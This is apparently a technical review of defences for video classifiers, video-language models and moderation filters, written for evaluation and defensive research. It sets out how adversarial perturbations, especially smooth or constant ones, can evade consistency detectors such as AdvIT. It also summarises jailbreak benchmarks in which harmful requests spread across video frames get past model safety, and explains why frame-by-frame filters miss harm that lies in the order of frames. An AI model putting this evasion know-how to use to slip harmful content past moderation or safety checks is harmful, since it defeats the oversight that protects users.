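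Tests built around brief events show a clearer loss of accuracy. In *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B from 27.3% to 19.4%, and that of two other models by 2.4 and 5.2 points. Qwen's accuracy fell from 21.4% to 11.0% on counting questions but did not fall on questions about whether an event was visible at all.

A model can also list events in the right order without relying on their order in the video. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the events of instructional videos in order. The models got the whole list right for 25% to 41% of the original videos, but for fewer than 3% after the events were rearranged. When a model went from right to wrong on a video, it gave the same list both times in at least 78% of cases. For example, GPT-4o listed arranging stones, lighting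 a campfire and then looking at the ashes, even when the video began with the ashes.

Shuffling would do little visible harm to such answers when events follow a familiar routine. But models can also read the order from the frames when events follow no routine. On videos made of four unrelated actions, GPT-4o listed all four correctly 80% of the time, and shuffling the frames would have removed the information it used. A moderator also needs that information to tell whether a shove came before or after a fall.

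It is also unclear where in the pipeline to shuffle. If a model samples 32 frames from a five-minute video, moving a sampled frame by three positions shifts it by nearly half a minute. Moving a frame by three positions in the full file, before sampling, shifts it by only a tenth of a second, which preserves the order of events. But the sampler would then pick up a neighbouring frame with its own perturbation. Many video-language models also encode sampled frames one at a time or in pairs, so a perturbation may work equally well wherever its frame is placed. None of these experiments on video-language models included a perturbation, so they don't show whether shuffling would disrupt one.

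### Restoring the motion

*Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* keeps the frames in order and adjusts their pixels instead. The classifier it protects sees a video only as optical flow. One network, RAFT, estimates the flow between neighbouring frames, and a second network labels the action from it. Since an attack makes frames shifted along the flow match their neighbours less well, the defence searches for a small correction r to the video X that reduces the mismatch:

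r* = arg min L(X + r), with every pixel change at most 12/255

Here L is the sum of the differences between the shifted and real frames, plus a penalty for flow that varies too abruptly across the picture. The search takes 20 steps and re-estimates the flow at each one. It doesn't need the correct label or any examples of attacks. The size of r must be limited, because otherwise the search could remove the mismatch by turning the whole clip into a single colour.

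On 1,000 clips from UCF-101, accuracy was as follows:

| Input | No defence | Motion restored |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.6% | 84.0% |
| Dense attack, 4/255 | 14.7% | 78.5% |
| Dense attack, 8/255 | 10.5% | 73.9% |
| Dense attack, 16/255 | 6.2% | 54.5% |

Replacing the correction with random noise left accuracy at 10.9% under the 8/255 attack, so the gain there comes from searching for consistent motion rather than from disturbing the pixels. Against an attack on a single frame, however, noise alone achieved much of the gain. It raised accuracy from 34.3% to 59.1%, while restoring the motion raised it to 76.6%.

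Three further tests, on 200 clips, used attackers who knew the method. The first attacker tried to keep the mismatch low while changing the label, and accuracy with the defence was still 65.0%. The second tried to leave the estimated flow unchanged. This attack was weak even against the undefended classifier, which scored 64.5%, and the defence raised accuracy to 68.5%. The third accounted for the repair when computing the perturbation, and accuracy fell to 20.5%. The undefended classifier scored 18.5% on the same attacked clips, so the repair corrected a net four of the 200.

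A more demanding version also checks the flow backwards in time and between frames half a clip apart. With it, the classifier reached 25.5% accuracy against the third attacker, but accuracy on clean clips fell from 85.5% to 81.0%. Three in four attacked clips still got a wrong label, though the paper calls the defence robust under strong adaptive attacks. The defence does make the attack harder for someone who plans for it, since the ordinary attack leaves an undefended classifier at 10.5%.

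The repair is also slow. One pass over a 64-frame clip, about two seconds of video, took 17.6 seconds and 27 gigabytes of graphics memory, even after the researchers made the flow network more efficient. The search adds 20 rounds of flow estimation, though with a shortened version of the network. Cuts in the video would also cause problems, because the search would push the frames on either side of the cut to match.

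### Averaging neighbouring frames

Blending each frame with its neighbours takes much less computation. The best evidence of its effect on perturbations comes from *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which studies perturbations that people add to their own videos before posting them, so that others cannot use the footage to make a video generator imitate their face. In this setting the attacker is the one trying to remove the perturbation, but a filter that succeeds might also remove a hostile perturbation from an upload.

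Huang and colleagues measure what is left with a retention rate:

ρ = ‖E(T(V′)) − E(T(V))‖² / ‖E(V′) − E(V)‖²

V is the clean video, V′ is the perturbed one, T is the filter, and E is the encoder that compresses a video before the generator uses it. The numerator is how far the perturbation moves the encoder's output with the filter, and the denominator is how far it moves the output without the filter. A rate near 0 means the filter has removed nearly all of the effect, and a rate of 1 means the filter has not weakened it.

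They tried seven filters, including ones that averaged over two or five frames, replaced a frame with the average of the frames on either side, removed rapid changes (a low-pass filter), or dropped 30% of the frames at random and filled the gaps with copies. When they computed the perturbation for each frame independently, almost none of its effect remained after any of the seven filters. The more similar the perturbation was from one frame to the next, the more of its effect remained.

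Simple arithmetic shows why slow changes have an advantage. The table gives the share of a pattern's strength that remains in the pixels at 24 frames per second:

| Filter | Constant pattern | One cycle per second | Sign flips every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two neighbouring frames | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Average of the frames on either side | 100% | 97% | 100%, with the sign reversed |
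| Average of five frames | 100% | 93% | 20% |
| Gaussian average (standard deviation of two frames) | 100% | 87% | 0% |

This weakening is only part of the explanation. Averaging two unrelated patterns of equal strength leaves about 71% of that strength, and dropping 30% of the frames leaves the other 70% unchanged, yet both filters nearly eliminated the effect of the independent perturbations. The filters probably also place patterns on frames and at positions they were not computed for, as shuffling does.

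In a second test, Huang and colleagues trained a video generator on protected footage and scored how closely the faces it produced resembled the real person. Without protection the similarity was 0.623. The first perturbation below was computed for a whole video at once, with nothing to keep it alike across frames. The second was built to change little between frames:

| Filter | Unconstrained perturbation | Temporally consistent perturbation |
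|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.160 |
| Average of five frames | 0.463 | 0.136 |
| Gaussian average | 0.469 | 0.111 |
| Low-pass | 0.503 | 0.097 |

Low similarity means that the perturbation still works. The unconstrained perturbation was stronger before filtering, which removed most of its effect. Huang and colleagues call that protection fully erased, although similarity stayed below 0.623, perhaps partly because the filters blur the footage. The consistent perturbation lost none of its effect on this measure. If the low-pass filter is applied to a whole 121-frame clip, it removes any pattern that repeats faster than about every 17 frames. The consistent perturbation repeats every nine frames, so almost nothing except the part that stays constant across frames can have passed through, and that part was enough to keep similarity low.

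The data support the rule that slow changes survive averaging better than fast ones, at least for the encoders of video generators and for perturbations larger than the usual 8/255. Huang and colleagues did not test classifiers or video-language models. The retention rate also does not measure the filter's effect on the video itself, and averaging five frames blurs anything that moves quickly. Like a flow-based detector, the filter would have to run before sampling.

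Shuffling or averaging frames would not remove a perturbation that is the same in every frame, though keeping it constant makes the attack somewhat weaker. When Hwang and colleagues restricted their attack to adding the same pattern to every frame, the four classifiers labelled only 8% to 28% of the videos correctly, compared with 0.3% to 8% under the unrestricted attack.

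## Perturbations that stay smooth over time

A perturbation that stays the same in every frame may also pass a consistency detector, because it is less likely to make the model treat neighbouring frames differently. Whether it passes depends on how robust the detector is to adaptive attacks.

An attacker who ignores the detector only needs the model's output to be wrong. An adaptive attacker needs two things at once:

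f(X + δ) ≠ y and D(X + δ) < τ

Here X is the video, δ the perturbation, f the model and y the correct label. D is the detector's suspicion score, and τ is the threshold at which it raises an alarm. An attack computed only for the first condition meets the second only by chance. A high AUC against such attacks shows that perturbations tend to look suspicious when the attacker doesn't try to avoid detection, but not how hard it would be to find one that meets both conditions. A defence can perform far worse once attackers take it into account, as Hwang and colleagues' shuffling defence did.

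*Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives two rules for testing a new attack. Researchers should run it against strong defences adapted to expose its weaknesses, and the defender should know how the attack works. The same rules apply to a new defence with the roles reversed. A fair test of a consistency detector therefore needs an attacker who knows how the detector measures consistency and tries to keep the outputs consistent.

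### Measuring smoothness

Let δₜ be the perturbation added to frame t. Its first difference is the change from one frame to the next, and its second difference is how much that change itself changes:

first difference: δₜ₊₁ − δₜ

second difference: δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁

The first and second differences between frames are both zero for a pattern that stays the same. If the pattern brightens by the same amount every frame, the first difference is constant and the second is zero. If it flips sign every frame, both are large.

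PAT, Thakur and Li's detector, examines transition frames, which are half the second difference of the video. A perturbation therefore affects PAT's input only through its own second difference. If the perturbation is constant or changes at a steady rate, its second difference is zero and PAT receives the same input as for a clean video, except where a pixel is already at its darkest or brightest value. The dense attacks that PAT did detect must have changed at an uneven rate from frame to frame.

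Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, used both differences to limit how visible a perturbation was over time. Their attack adds a single colour offset to each whole frame, making it slightly brighter, darker or tinted. There is no pattern within the picture, so a viewer may mistake the effect for a change in the lighting. They describe each perturbation with two averages:

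thickness = (1/3T) Σₜ Σ_c |δₜ,c|

roughness = (1/3T) Σₜ Σ_c |δₜ₊₁,c − δₜ,c|

T is the number of frames and c runs over the three colour channels. Thickness is the average size of the offset, and roughness is the average size of its change between consecutive frames, with the last frame treated as being followed by the first. Both are percentages of the full range of pixel values, so 1% is about 2.5 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

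The attacker had full access to the classifier in these tests:

| Perturbation | Classifier | Videos misclassified | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for one video | I3D | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| Made for one video | R(2+1)D | 93.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Made for one action | I3D | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Made for all videos | I3D | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Made for all videos | R3D | 90.3% | 17.8% | 25.5% |
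| Made for all videos, starting at any frame | I3D | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

These classifiers predate today's video-language models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The figures also show that a perturbation can have low roughness without being very smooth. The single-video perturbations on I3D change by only about two steps per frame, but their average size, or thickness, is just two or three steps. Dividing roughness by thickness removes the effect of size. A pattern that switches at random between two equal and opposite values has a ratio of 1. The single-video perturbations on I3D have a ratio of about 0.8, and the general one for R3D has a ratio of 1.4. Most of these perturbations therefore change nearly as much as random flicker of the same size, or more. The general one for I3D changes by about 40 steps per frame, which a viewer would easily notice.

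### Frames that agree on the wrong label

Jia and colleagues' exception index counts only frames whose label differs from both neighbours' labels, so it misses wrong labels that neighbouring frames share. Suppose a 40-frame clip shows archery and an attack makes the network label some of the frames golf. Under their thresholds, the results would be as follows:

| Labels | Wrong frames | Exception index | Result |
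|---|---|---|---|
| Six isolated frames of golf | 6 | 0.15 | Clean |
| Archery and golf in turn | 20 | 0.95 | Dense attack |
| Two of archery, two of golf, repeated | 20 | 0 | Clean |
| Golf throughout | 40 | 0 | Clean |

Changing the thresholds would not catch the last two clips. Labels also flicker on clean footage, so a clip labelled golf in every frame would score lower than many clean clips. A rule that flagged unusually steady labels would also flag a clean video of one person doing one thing.

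To exploit this, an attacker would have to make each frame produce the same wrong label on its own, because the detector's network has no memory between frames. An attack aimed only at the whole video's label doesn't have to do that, and may leave the separate frames with a mix of labels. Jia and colleagues tested only black-box attacks, so their results don't show how often an informed attacker could succeed.

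AdvIT compares richer outputs, such as label maps and sets of scores, but it still treats agreement between a frame and its pseudo-frame as a sign that nobody has tampered with the video, even though the model can make the same mistake on both.

### AdvIT's adaptive test

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT against an attacker who knew the method. The attack searches for a change Eₜ to the current frame that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on both that frame and the pseudo-frames built from earlier ones. Because AdvIT adds random noise to the optical flow, the attack averages over 30 samples of the noise at each step to find a change that works on most of them. Averaging over random samples is a standard way to test a randomised defence.

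The attack barely changed the detection rate, but how much this shows depends on what the attacker could change. In the formula in the paper's supplement, the pseudo-frame is:

X̂ = warp(R(Xₜ₋ᵢ, Xₜ + Eₜ) + α, Xₜ₋ᵢ)

R estimates the flow and α is the noise. The attacker's change appears only in the flow estimate, because the warp moves pixels from the earlier frame, Xₜ₋ᵢ, which the attacker has not modified. To fool the model on the pseudo-frame, the attack must distort the estimated motion so that these clean pixels land in an arrangement that causes the attacker's chosen error. The noise then disturbs that arrangement. This is much harder than perturbing the earlier frame directly, so it isn't surprising that the attack barely affected detection.

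Someone who uploads a video controls all its frames. If the earlier frame is also perturbed, the warp copies that perturbation into the pseudo-frame along with the pixels. In a still scene the flow is close to zero, so the copy stays almost where it was, apart from the effect of the noise. Matching perturbations could then produce the same wrong output on the real frame and the pseudo-frame, which the formula doesn't account for. Xiao and colleagues' main tests did include perturbed earlier frames, but that attack wasn't designed to evade AdvIT. The supplement therefore doesn't show how AdvIT would perform against an attacker who changes every frame and also tries to evade the detector.

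Xiao and colleagues also found that the detector was hard to evade when it used a different flow network from the one the attacker had prepared for. Keeping the flow network secret may therefore help against an attack that works by distorting the flow, but it would not help against a perturbation that evades the detector without distorting the flow.

Xie and colleagues provide evidence that such perturbations exist. They made two types of perturbation that vary continuously across the picture and over time, added them to 200 clean videos of human actions and surveillance scenes, and ran AdvIT with three earlier frames. Its AUC was between 54.2% and 64.8%, not far above guessing. Against three older attacks that compute perturbations separately for each frame, its AUC was between 97.2% and 99.8%. At a fixed threshold, AdvIT caught 10% to 22% of the videos with continuous perturbations and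 flagged 2% to 5% of clean ones.

These results also help explain why AdvIT performed poorly in Song and colleagues' later test, which used the same threshold and number of earlier frames. The low AUC shows that a different threshold would have barely improved detection of Xie and colleagues' perturbations.

Besides being hard to detect, the perturbations misled two undefended classifiers on 82% to 84% of the action videos, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Xie and colleagues didn't assume the attacker knew either classifier. They also didn't design the perturbations to evade detection and only checked for this afterwards. An attacker who took AdvIT's score into account in the design could presumably evade it more effectively.

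### What smoothness costs the attacker

A detector could still be useful if it forced attackers to use weaker or more visible perturbations. Some strong attacks benefit from inconsistency between frames. Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) observed in *Breaking Temporal Consistency* that an image classifier computes similar features for neighbouring frames of a clean video, and they designed a perturbation to make those features less alike. Adding the same perturbation to every video misled six classifiers on an average of 79.3% of Kinetics-400 videos, compared with 65.9% for the closest earlier method. On UCF-101, the figures were 52.0% and 30.5%.

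Some of this improvement may come from the random noise that the method also used to help the perturbation work on unfamiliar videos. But Kim and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, making neighbouring frames less alike helped more than using extra noise.

Lu and colleagues measured more directly how much inconsistency between frames contributes to an attack, and found that it contributes little. They attacked four systems that find actions in long videos. A basic attack lowered average precision from about 50% to 10.98%, and adding a term that made neighbouring frames' features less alike lowered it to 9.90%. When the attack already included their other main improvement, the same term lowered the score from 4.00% to 3.32%. Dropping the term would therefore weaken an attack only slightly. Requiring the perturbation to be smooth could weaken it more, because a perturbation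 computed without the term can still vary between frames.

Pony and colleagues measured the cost of smoothness itself on a video of someone juggling. They made two perturbations that both fooled I3D, one as small as possible and the other as smooth as possible:

| Aim | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 2.97% | 4.84% |
| Smoothest | 7.45% | 2.20% |

Cutting the roughness by more than half raised the perturbation's average size from about 8 to 19 steps on the 0–255 scale, well above the usual limit of 8. Pony and colleagues chose a difficult video to make the contrast clear, so the increase may be smaller for others. They considered the smoother perturbation less noticeable despite its larger size. Judging perturbations by a limit on pixel changes may therefore overstate how much smoothness hinders an attacker who mainly wants to keep human viewers from noticing.

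When the limit on pixel changes stays fixed, keeping the perturbation smooth over time lowers the attack's success rate. The drop may be modest, since Hwang and colleagues' attack still fooled all four classifiers on most videos when every frame carried the same pattern.

An attacker can also alter inconspicuous details instead of adding noise-like patterns. The attack in *ReToMe-VA* (2024) does this with a generative video model. Compared with other attacks, it ranked in the top two on all five measures of temporal quality, including smooth motion and lack of flicker. These measures are only indirect evidence that the attack would evade detectors, because a model's outputs can still change sharply between two frames that look alike.

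Research on optical flow has compared effect and detectability more directly. In *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, Koren, Talker and colleagues attacked networks that estimate motion in driving footage, aiming to corrupt the estimated motion of vehicles. In a more careful version, they also tried to leave the estimates for the rest of the scene unchanged. They call this consistency, so their results concern consistency across the picture rather than smoothness over time.

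One of Koren and colleagues' detection scores is nevertheless close to the checks used on video. It shifts one frame along the estimated flow and measures how much the result differs from the other frame. They varied the attack's strength in eight steps and at each step compared the detection score with the error in a system that estimates the time until a collision. The careful version had up to three times as much impact at the same detection score. When the attack could change the whole image, the careful version distorted the vehicles' motion 60% more and the rest of the scene 60% less. When it could change only the vehicles' own pixels, the difference between the two versions in the collision test was much smaller.

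In these tests, hiding the attack did not make it weaker. Keeping it smooth over time may be harder, since the perturbation in the juggling example had to be clearly larger to stay smooth. The results still show that attackers can distort flow estimates with very small changes, which matters for any detector that relies on those estimates.

### What a convincing evaluation would contain

A convincing evaluation would let the attacker change all frames together, with full knowledge of the detector and its threshold. For a randomised detector such as AdvIT, the testers should increase the number of noise samples until the result stops changing. Thirty samples may be enough, but testing only that number can't establish it. The testers should also confirm that the attack succeeds when they remove the limit on the perturbation's size. If it still fails, the search for a perturbation is probably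 at fault, and the attack's failure under the normal limit is weak evidence that the detector works.

The main result should be the share of videos that both fool the model and pass the detector, at a stated false-alarm rate. Neither the attack's success rate nor the detector's AUC gives this share alone. One of Xie and colleagues' perturbations fooled one classifier on 83.7% of action videos, and AdvIT detected 12%. If the two outcomes were independent, about 74% of the videos would have fooled the classifier without raising an alarm. With the same success rate and 95% detection, the share would be about 4%.

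Testers should report that share for a range of perturbation sizes and roughness levels, much as Koren and colleagues plotted impact against detection score. A detector that misses some smooth attacks might still force attackers to double the size of their perturbations, and a single detection rate would not show this benefit. The tests should include constant patterns, slowly drifting patterns, colour changes across the whole frame, and attacks that give every frame the same wrong label.

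The clean videos need to be chosen with equal care, because a detector sensitive enough to catch a faint flicker could also flag concert lighting, camera flashes or a cloud passing over the sun. Testing on short clips filmed in steady light would underestimate those false alarms.

The defender should also have a chance to adapt to the attack. Xie and colleagues trained a detector on their own kind of perturbation, and it caught 44.5% to 56.5% of the attacks while flagging 4.2% to 8.2% of clean videos. It caught many more attacks than AdvIT but also raised more false alarms. Training it required knowing the form of the attack in advance, and it was too slow for live video.

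For footage from a fixed camera, Xie and colleagues suggest comparing each frame with a stored picture of the background. A constant perturbation could then stand out, as long as the stored picture is clean. They also suggest tracking a moving object from frame to frame, since the perturbation on it changes as it crosses the picture. A smooth perturbation does not automatically evade either check, but tracking objects would take too much computation for most live uses.

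Few such evaluations exist. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) calls research on video defences "notably lacking", and the detector it cites for temporal consistency is still AdvIT, from 2019. Video-language models need their own tests, because smoothness may weaken attacks on them by a different amount. Many encode sampled frames one at a time or in pairs, so an attacker may gain little from making neighbouring frames differ. A constant pattern also has the practical advantage of appearing in whichever frames the sampler chooses.

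## Filtering sampled frames one at a time

A frame filter checks for harmful content, unlike the defences against perturbations. It uses an image guard, a model trained to recognise nudity, violence and similar material in pictures. To apply it to video, developers must also choose which frames to check and how to combine the frame scores into one verdict.

### Combining the scores

Let s(fₜ) be the guard's score for frame t, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. Under the maximum rule, the filter blocks the video if the highest score among the sampled frames exceeds a threshold τ:

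max s(fₜ) > τ

*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the rule that real pipelines use. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) gives an example from a released set of video generators. The filter turns every generated frame into a vector, a small network classifies each vector, and the system flags the whole video if any frame falls into an unsafe class.

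With the maximum rule, a single frame is enough to block a video, whether it shows violence or was scored high by mistake. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of single mistakes, but also of short violent scenes. If 4 of 100 frames show violence and score 0.9, and the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.084, which is lower than the average for a harmless video whose frames all score 0.1.

A third option is to require a minimum number of flagged frames. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, did this for fire and smoke, which a detector can confuse with clouds, steam or grey surfaces. Requiring confirmation over several frames, together with other filters, cut the false-alarm rate from 52% of clips to 4%. The system still detected 23 of 24 real cases, one fewer than before. Fires usually last long enough for this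 to work, but a violent shot may be over in a second.

### From frame errors to video errors

Suppose a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames and its errors are independent. Under the maximum rule, the chance of blocking a harmless video after checking n frames is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If a guard blocks a video whenever it flags any frame, and each harmless frame has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, it will block 7.7% of harmless videos when it checks 8 frames per video, 27.5% with 32 frames and 63.4% with 100. To block only 1% of harmless videos at 100 frames, the guard could wrongly flag no more than about one frame in 10,000.

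Requiring more flagged frames reduces false alarms but misses more harm. The table assumes 100 sampled frames. The last column is for a harmful scene that appears in four of them, when the guard recognises each harmful frame 80% of the time:

| Flagged frames required | Harmless videos blocked | Harmful scenes caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 26.4% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 81.9% |
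| 4 | 1.8% | 41.0% |

Frames from the same video are not independent. A guard that mistakes ketchup for blood will probably keep doing so while the ketchup is in view. If every frame of a video got the same verdict, the false-alarm rate would stay at 1% however many frames the filter checked. The true rate for such a guard should lie between 1% and the 63% expected if frames were independent.

*Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams* (2026) shows how strongly errors can cluster, though its detector looks for tampering rather than harmful content. On 100 authentic videos, it wrongly flagged 865 of 37,423 frames, or 2.3%. All of these frames came from five videos, an average of 173 each, whereas independent errors would have produced a false alarm in almost every video. In one of the five, a sudden change of light or a jerk of the camera caused the errors. Clustering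 therefore makes the maximum rule much less harmful than it would be if errors were independent. It also makes a minimum count less useful, since requiring three flagged frames would probably have cleared few of those five videos.

Checking more frames of the same short video also adds fewer false alarms than it would if errors on different frames were independent. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran an image guard on five-second generated videos that viewers watch during generation. The guard wrongly interrupted 0.9% of harmless videos when it checked 2 frames per second and 1.3% when it checked 16. Independent errors would have raised the share interrupted to about 6%, assuming the same threshold at both frame rates. But the test included only 225 harmless videos, so the observed difference is one video.

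An operator can avoid the independence assumption by setting the threshold on whole videos. Cao, Guo and colleagues took the highest frame score from each of 30 harmless clips and chose a threshold that about 5% of the clips exceeded. Thirty clips were far too few to give a stable threshold, which ranged from 0.28 to 0.88 when they resampled the clips. A threshold set on short clips may also flag too many harmless long videos, which contain more scenes that could score high by mistake.

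### A filter that checks one frame

Kang and colleagues tested a filter that checks a single frame. Their benchmark, MCV SafetyBench, starts from 1,460 harmful requests in 13 categories, from illegal activity and hate speech to tailored financial advice. For each request, they generated four two-second clips of related scenes and joined them into one video. A second version of each video also shows the request as text at the bottom of the frame, for a total of 2,920 videos.

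They gave the videos to eight open video-language models at four frames per second. Every model was most vulnerable with all four clips, but the size of the effect varied widely. With written requests, going from one clip to four raised the attack success rate from 69.0% to 80.3% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 72.4% to 73.2% on Qwen3-VL-8B. Two closed models were more resistant, with four-clip rates of 40.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26.4% on GPT-5-mini.

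The idea for the filter came from a comparison between video and image input. Kang and colleagues gave four models frames from the same videos as separate images, and the models refused more readily. They also tried a still video showing only the written request, and a video that repeated one clip. The table gives average attack success rates:

| Model | Frames as images | Still video of the text | One clip repeated | Different clips as video |
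|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9% | 68.1% | 63.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.9% | 72.3% | 55.0% | 72.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5% | 64.7% | 44.9% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 33.4% | 40.8% | 28.3% | 49.9% |

Sending the frames as images lowered the success rate by 14 to 26 points. Kang and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training on images than on video. They also conclude that movement and variety make videos more dangerous, but the evidence for that is weaker. On Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, a motionless video of the text worked about as well as the moving clips. Repeating a clip also made the attack less successful than showing it once. On Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, the rate fell from 72.4% to about 55%. A lack of variety cannot explain that drop, because the single clip was no more varied.

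The filter picks one frame at random and shows it as an image to the same model that it is protecting. The accompanying prompt tells the model to look for text or objects that suggest harmful, illegal or dangerous activity, and to answer "I'm sorry" if it finds any. If the model gives that answer, the system blocks the video. Kang and colleagues compared the filter with two defences that only add a safety instruction to the prompt, using the four-clip videos with written requests:

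| Model | No defence | Safety Prompt | AdaShield | One-frame filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.27% | 70.48% | 73.49% | 33.63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.15% | 57.05% | 15.68% | 0.62% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.27% | 33.01% | 23.01% | 29.66% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 50.68% | 50.62% | 5.62% | 5.55% |
| Average | 67.34% | 52.79% | 29.45% | 17.37% |

The filter cut the average attack success rate by about three quarters. Much of its lead over AdaShield comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the other three models, the attack success rate averaged 11.9% with the filter and 14.8% with AdaShield, though AdaShield did better than the filter on InternVL3.5-8B.

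Kang and colleagues did not report how often the filter blocks harmless videos, so its usefulness is unknown. Qwen3-VL-8B could have reached its rate of 0.62% by answering "I'm sorry" to almost every picture. About 23% of the benchmark's requests concern legal, financial or health advice, so a filter that stops nearly all of them may also stop many ordinary questions. The researchers had made 100 harmless videos about subjects such as cooking and travel for another experiment. Running the filter on those would have given a first estimate of its false-alarm rate.

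The test also suits a one-frame filter unusually well because the written request stays on screen beneath the clips, so any random frame should show it. If harmful material appeared in only a tenth of the frames, a single random frame would miss it 90% of the time. Kang and colleagues did not test the filter on typed requests, where the frame would show only a scene related to the request, which might look harmless by itself.

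In *Scene Jail*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that a black-box attack still succeeded 72.3% of the time under image filtering when it spread the request over successive frames.

### Harm that no single frame shows

Reordering a video's frames does not change their highest score, their average score or the number of flagged frames. A filter that scores each frame separately and bases its verdict on any of these measures must therefore give a video and a shuffled copy the same verdict. If the order makes the original harmful and the shuffled copy is harmless, the filter must get one of them wrong. Cao, Guo and colleagues prove this for filters that use the highest score. A better image guard cannot solve the problem, because the separate frames do not contain information about their order.

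They also tested whether people depend on the order. They generated short videos from descriptions of harm that emerges over time, and selected 61 that an image guard had passed but a video-language model had judged harmful. They showed these, along with 64 harmless videos, to 110 people. Each person saw the videos in only one form and rated how harmful they were from 0 to 100. A rating above 50 counted as a decision to block:

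| What people saw | Selected videos blocked | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight still frames | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

People who saw eight stills together recognised most of the harm that viewers of the full video recognised. Judging the frames separately therefore lost much more information than reducing the video to eight frames did. The videos were deliberately hard cases, so the figures don't show how often a frame filter would fail on ordinary uploads.

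Checking every frame catches only some of the harmful videos that sampling misses. Cao, Guo and colleagues took a larger set of 107 generated videos that had passed an eight-frame check but were harmful according to the model judge, and scored all 97 frames of each. The guard would have caught 35 of them, because they contained a suspicious frame that the sampler had skipped. In the other 72, every frame passed.

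Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, study a broader version of the problem, in which each part of a video is harmless but the combination is not. For instance, the pairing of two ordinary scenes can imply a racist comparison. If a video V consists of parts V₁ to Vₖ, and S equals 1 for harmful material and 0 for harmless material, their definition requires:

S(Vᵢ) = 0 for every part, and S = 1 for some combination of two or more parts

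Some videos are harmful only when their parts are combined. These parts can be successive scenes, or the picture and the sound. A frame filter has no access to the sound, so it would miss a video whose narration makes a harmless picture harmful.

Such videos are hard to collect, because searches for keywords or suspicious images don't find them. Wang and colleagues therefore used AI agents to plan and generate them. One agent proposed a story, another checked that each part was harmless by itself, and a third checked that the whole was harmful. Others wrote the instructions for the video generator and an explanation of how the harm arose. Human reviewers removed 4.75% of the results, leaving 9,725 videos in eight categories. The meaning depends on successive scenes in 6,742 of them and on picture and sound together in the other 2,983. The researchers also made harmless videos on the same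 subjects to test for false alarms.

To check the dataset, 20 people judged 144 videos. One group watched whole videos and another saw the separate parts in shuffled order. For harmful videos that relied on successive scenes, 96.25% of judgments on whole videos were "harmful", compared with 2.5% on the parts. The parts of harmless videos were also judged harmful 2.5% of the time. Results were similar for real videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, at 93.75% for whole videos and 6.25% for parts. If people cannot recognise the harm from complete scenes shown separately, a guard that looks at single frames is unlikely to recognise it.

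Showing a model the whole video does not guarantee success either. Wang and colleagues tested 38 models, giving each one the video first with a general moderation prompt and then with a written safety policy. These are results for three of them on videos with harm spread over successive scenes:

| Model | Harm detected, general prompt | Harm detected, with policy | Harmless videos judged correctly, with policy |
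|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% | 100.0% |

An answer counted only if both the verdict and the explanation were correct, so a simple block-or-pass test might give higher figures. But the models also did badly on 128 real videos of this type. With the policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 35% of them and GPT-5.4 detected 19%.

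For three models, accuracy rose sharply up to eight frames, but between 8 and 64 frames no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.7 points. The models apparently had the relevant frames but failed to connect them. Asking them to reason through the connections step by step gave limited gains. Further training on the dataset's written explanations worked much better and improved detection by more than 60 points in the strongest trained models, without causing more errors on harmless videos. Detection also improved sharply on the real videos, so the models did not merely learn the style of the generated ones.

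How much a frame filter misses depends on the material. In Cao, Ding and colleagues' main test, users asked a video generator for harmful scenes, and viewers saw an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81 in each unsafe video. An image guard reduced this to 12.10 when it checked 2 frames per second and 9.36 when it checked 16, while a clip guard reduced it to 0.91. The comparison is biased towards the clip guard, because the clip guard's model also helped decide which frames counted as harmful.

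The image guard compared better with the researchers' own system when requests did not name any harm. At 2 frames per second, it cut the average number of harmful frames from 7.91 to 2.08, while their system left 3.26. The researchers explain that this kind of harm is mostly visible in a single frame. An image guard is therefore still useful for nudity, gore and other material that one picture can show, even though it cannot judge a sequence.

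### Eight frames or the whole file

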